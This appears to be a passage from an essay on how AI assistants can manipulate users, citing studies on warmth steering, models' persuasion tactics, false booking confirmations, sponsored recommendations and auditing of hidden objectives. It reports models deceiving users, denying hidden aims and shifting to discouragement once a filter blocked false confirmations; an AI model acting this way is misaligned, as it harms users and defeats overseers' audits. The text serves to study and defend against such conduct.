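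*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to raise or lower a model's warmth by altering its internal activity. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to models at five settings, from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, for four weeks of weekday conversations. This allows a fair comparison between levels of warmth, though the middle setting is just the model as its developer released it.

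An AI system can also influence its user in more open-ended ways than a puzzle game can. Salvi and colleagues had to read the conversations before they could sort the models' tactics into eleven types, and a model trained for another objective might use a tactic outside those types. A list of banned tactics would miss any tactic not on it, just as the filter in the booking experiment stopped false confirmations but not the discouragement that replaced them.

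People also rely on a chatbot's answers outside the conversation. Omar may lose an evening's study to an easier puzzle board, but a false booking confirmation can leave a traveller without a flight, and encouragement to use drugs can do far more harm. The same small percentage effects that game companies measure could therefore matter more in an assistant.

Users of AI assistants have two other advantages over players. They can change how the assistant answers, whereas a player can't ask a puzzle game for a fairer board. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that users could add to a question about flights. The most effective, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it leaves less room to describe one option lavishly and the rest briefly. It would not help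 someone whose AI companion pleads with her to stay. Users can also ask the assistant about its aims, but this is less dependable because developers can train a model to deny them. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains models to report their hidden objectives when questioned, even when they have a plausible cover story.

The other advantage is that outsiders can download and examine some AI models, which they can't do with the servers behind a live game. The auditing experiments depended on this access. But a downloaded model does not include the instructions, stored memories or advertising deals that a company adds when it runs the model as a service. Slingshot raised Ash's retention by changing only its written instructions, so an auditor with just the underlying model would have found no trace of the change.
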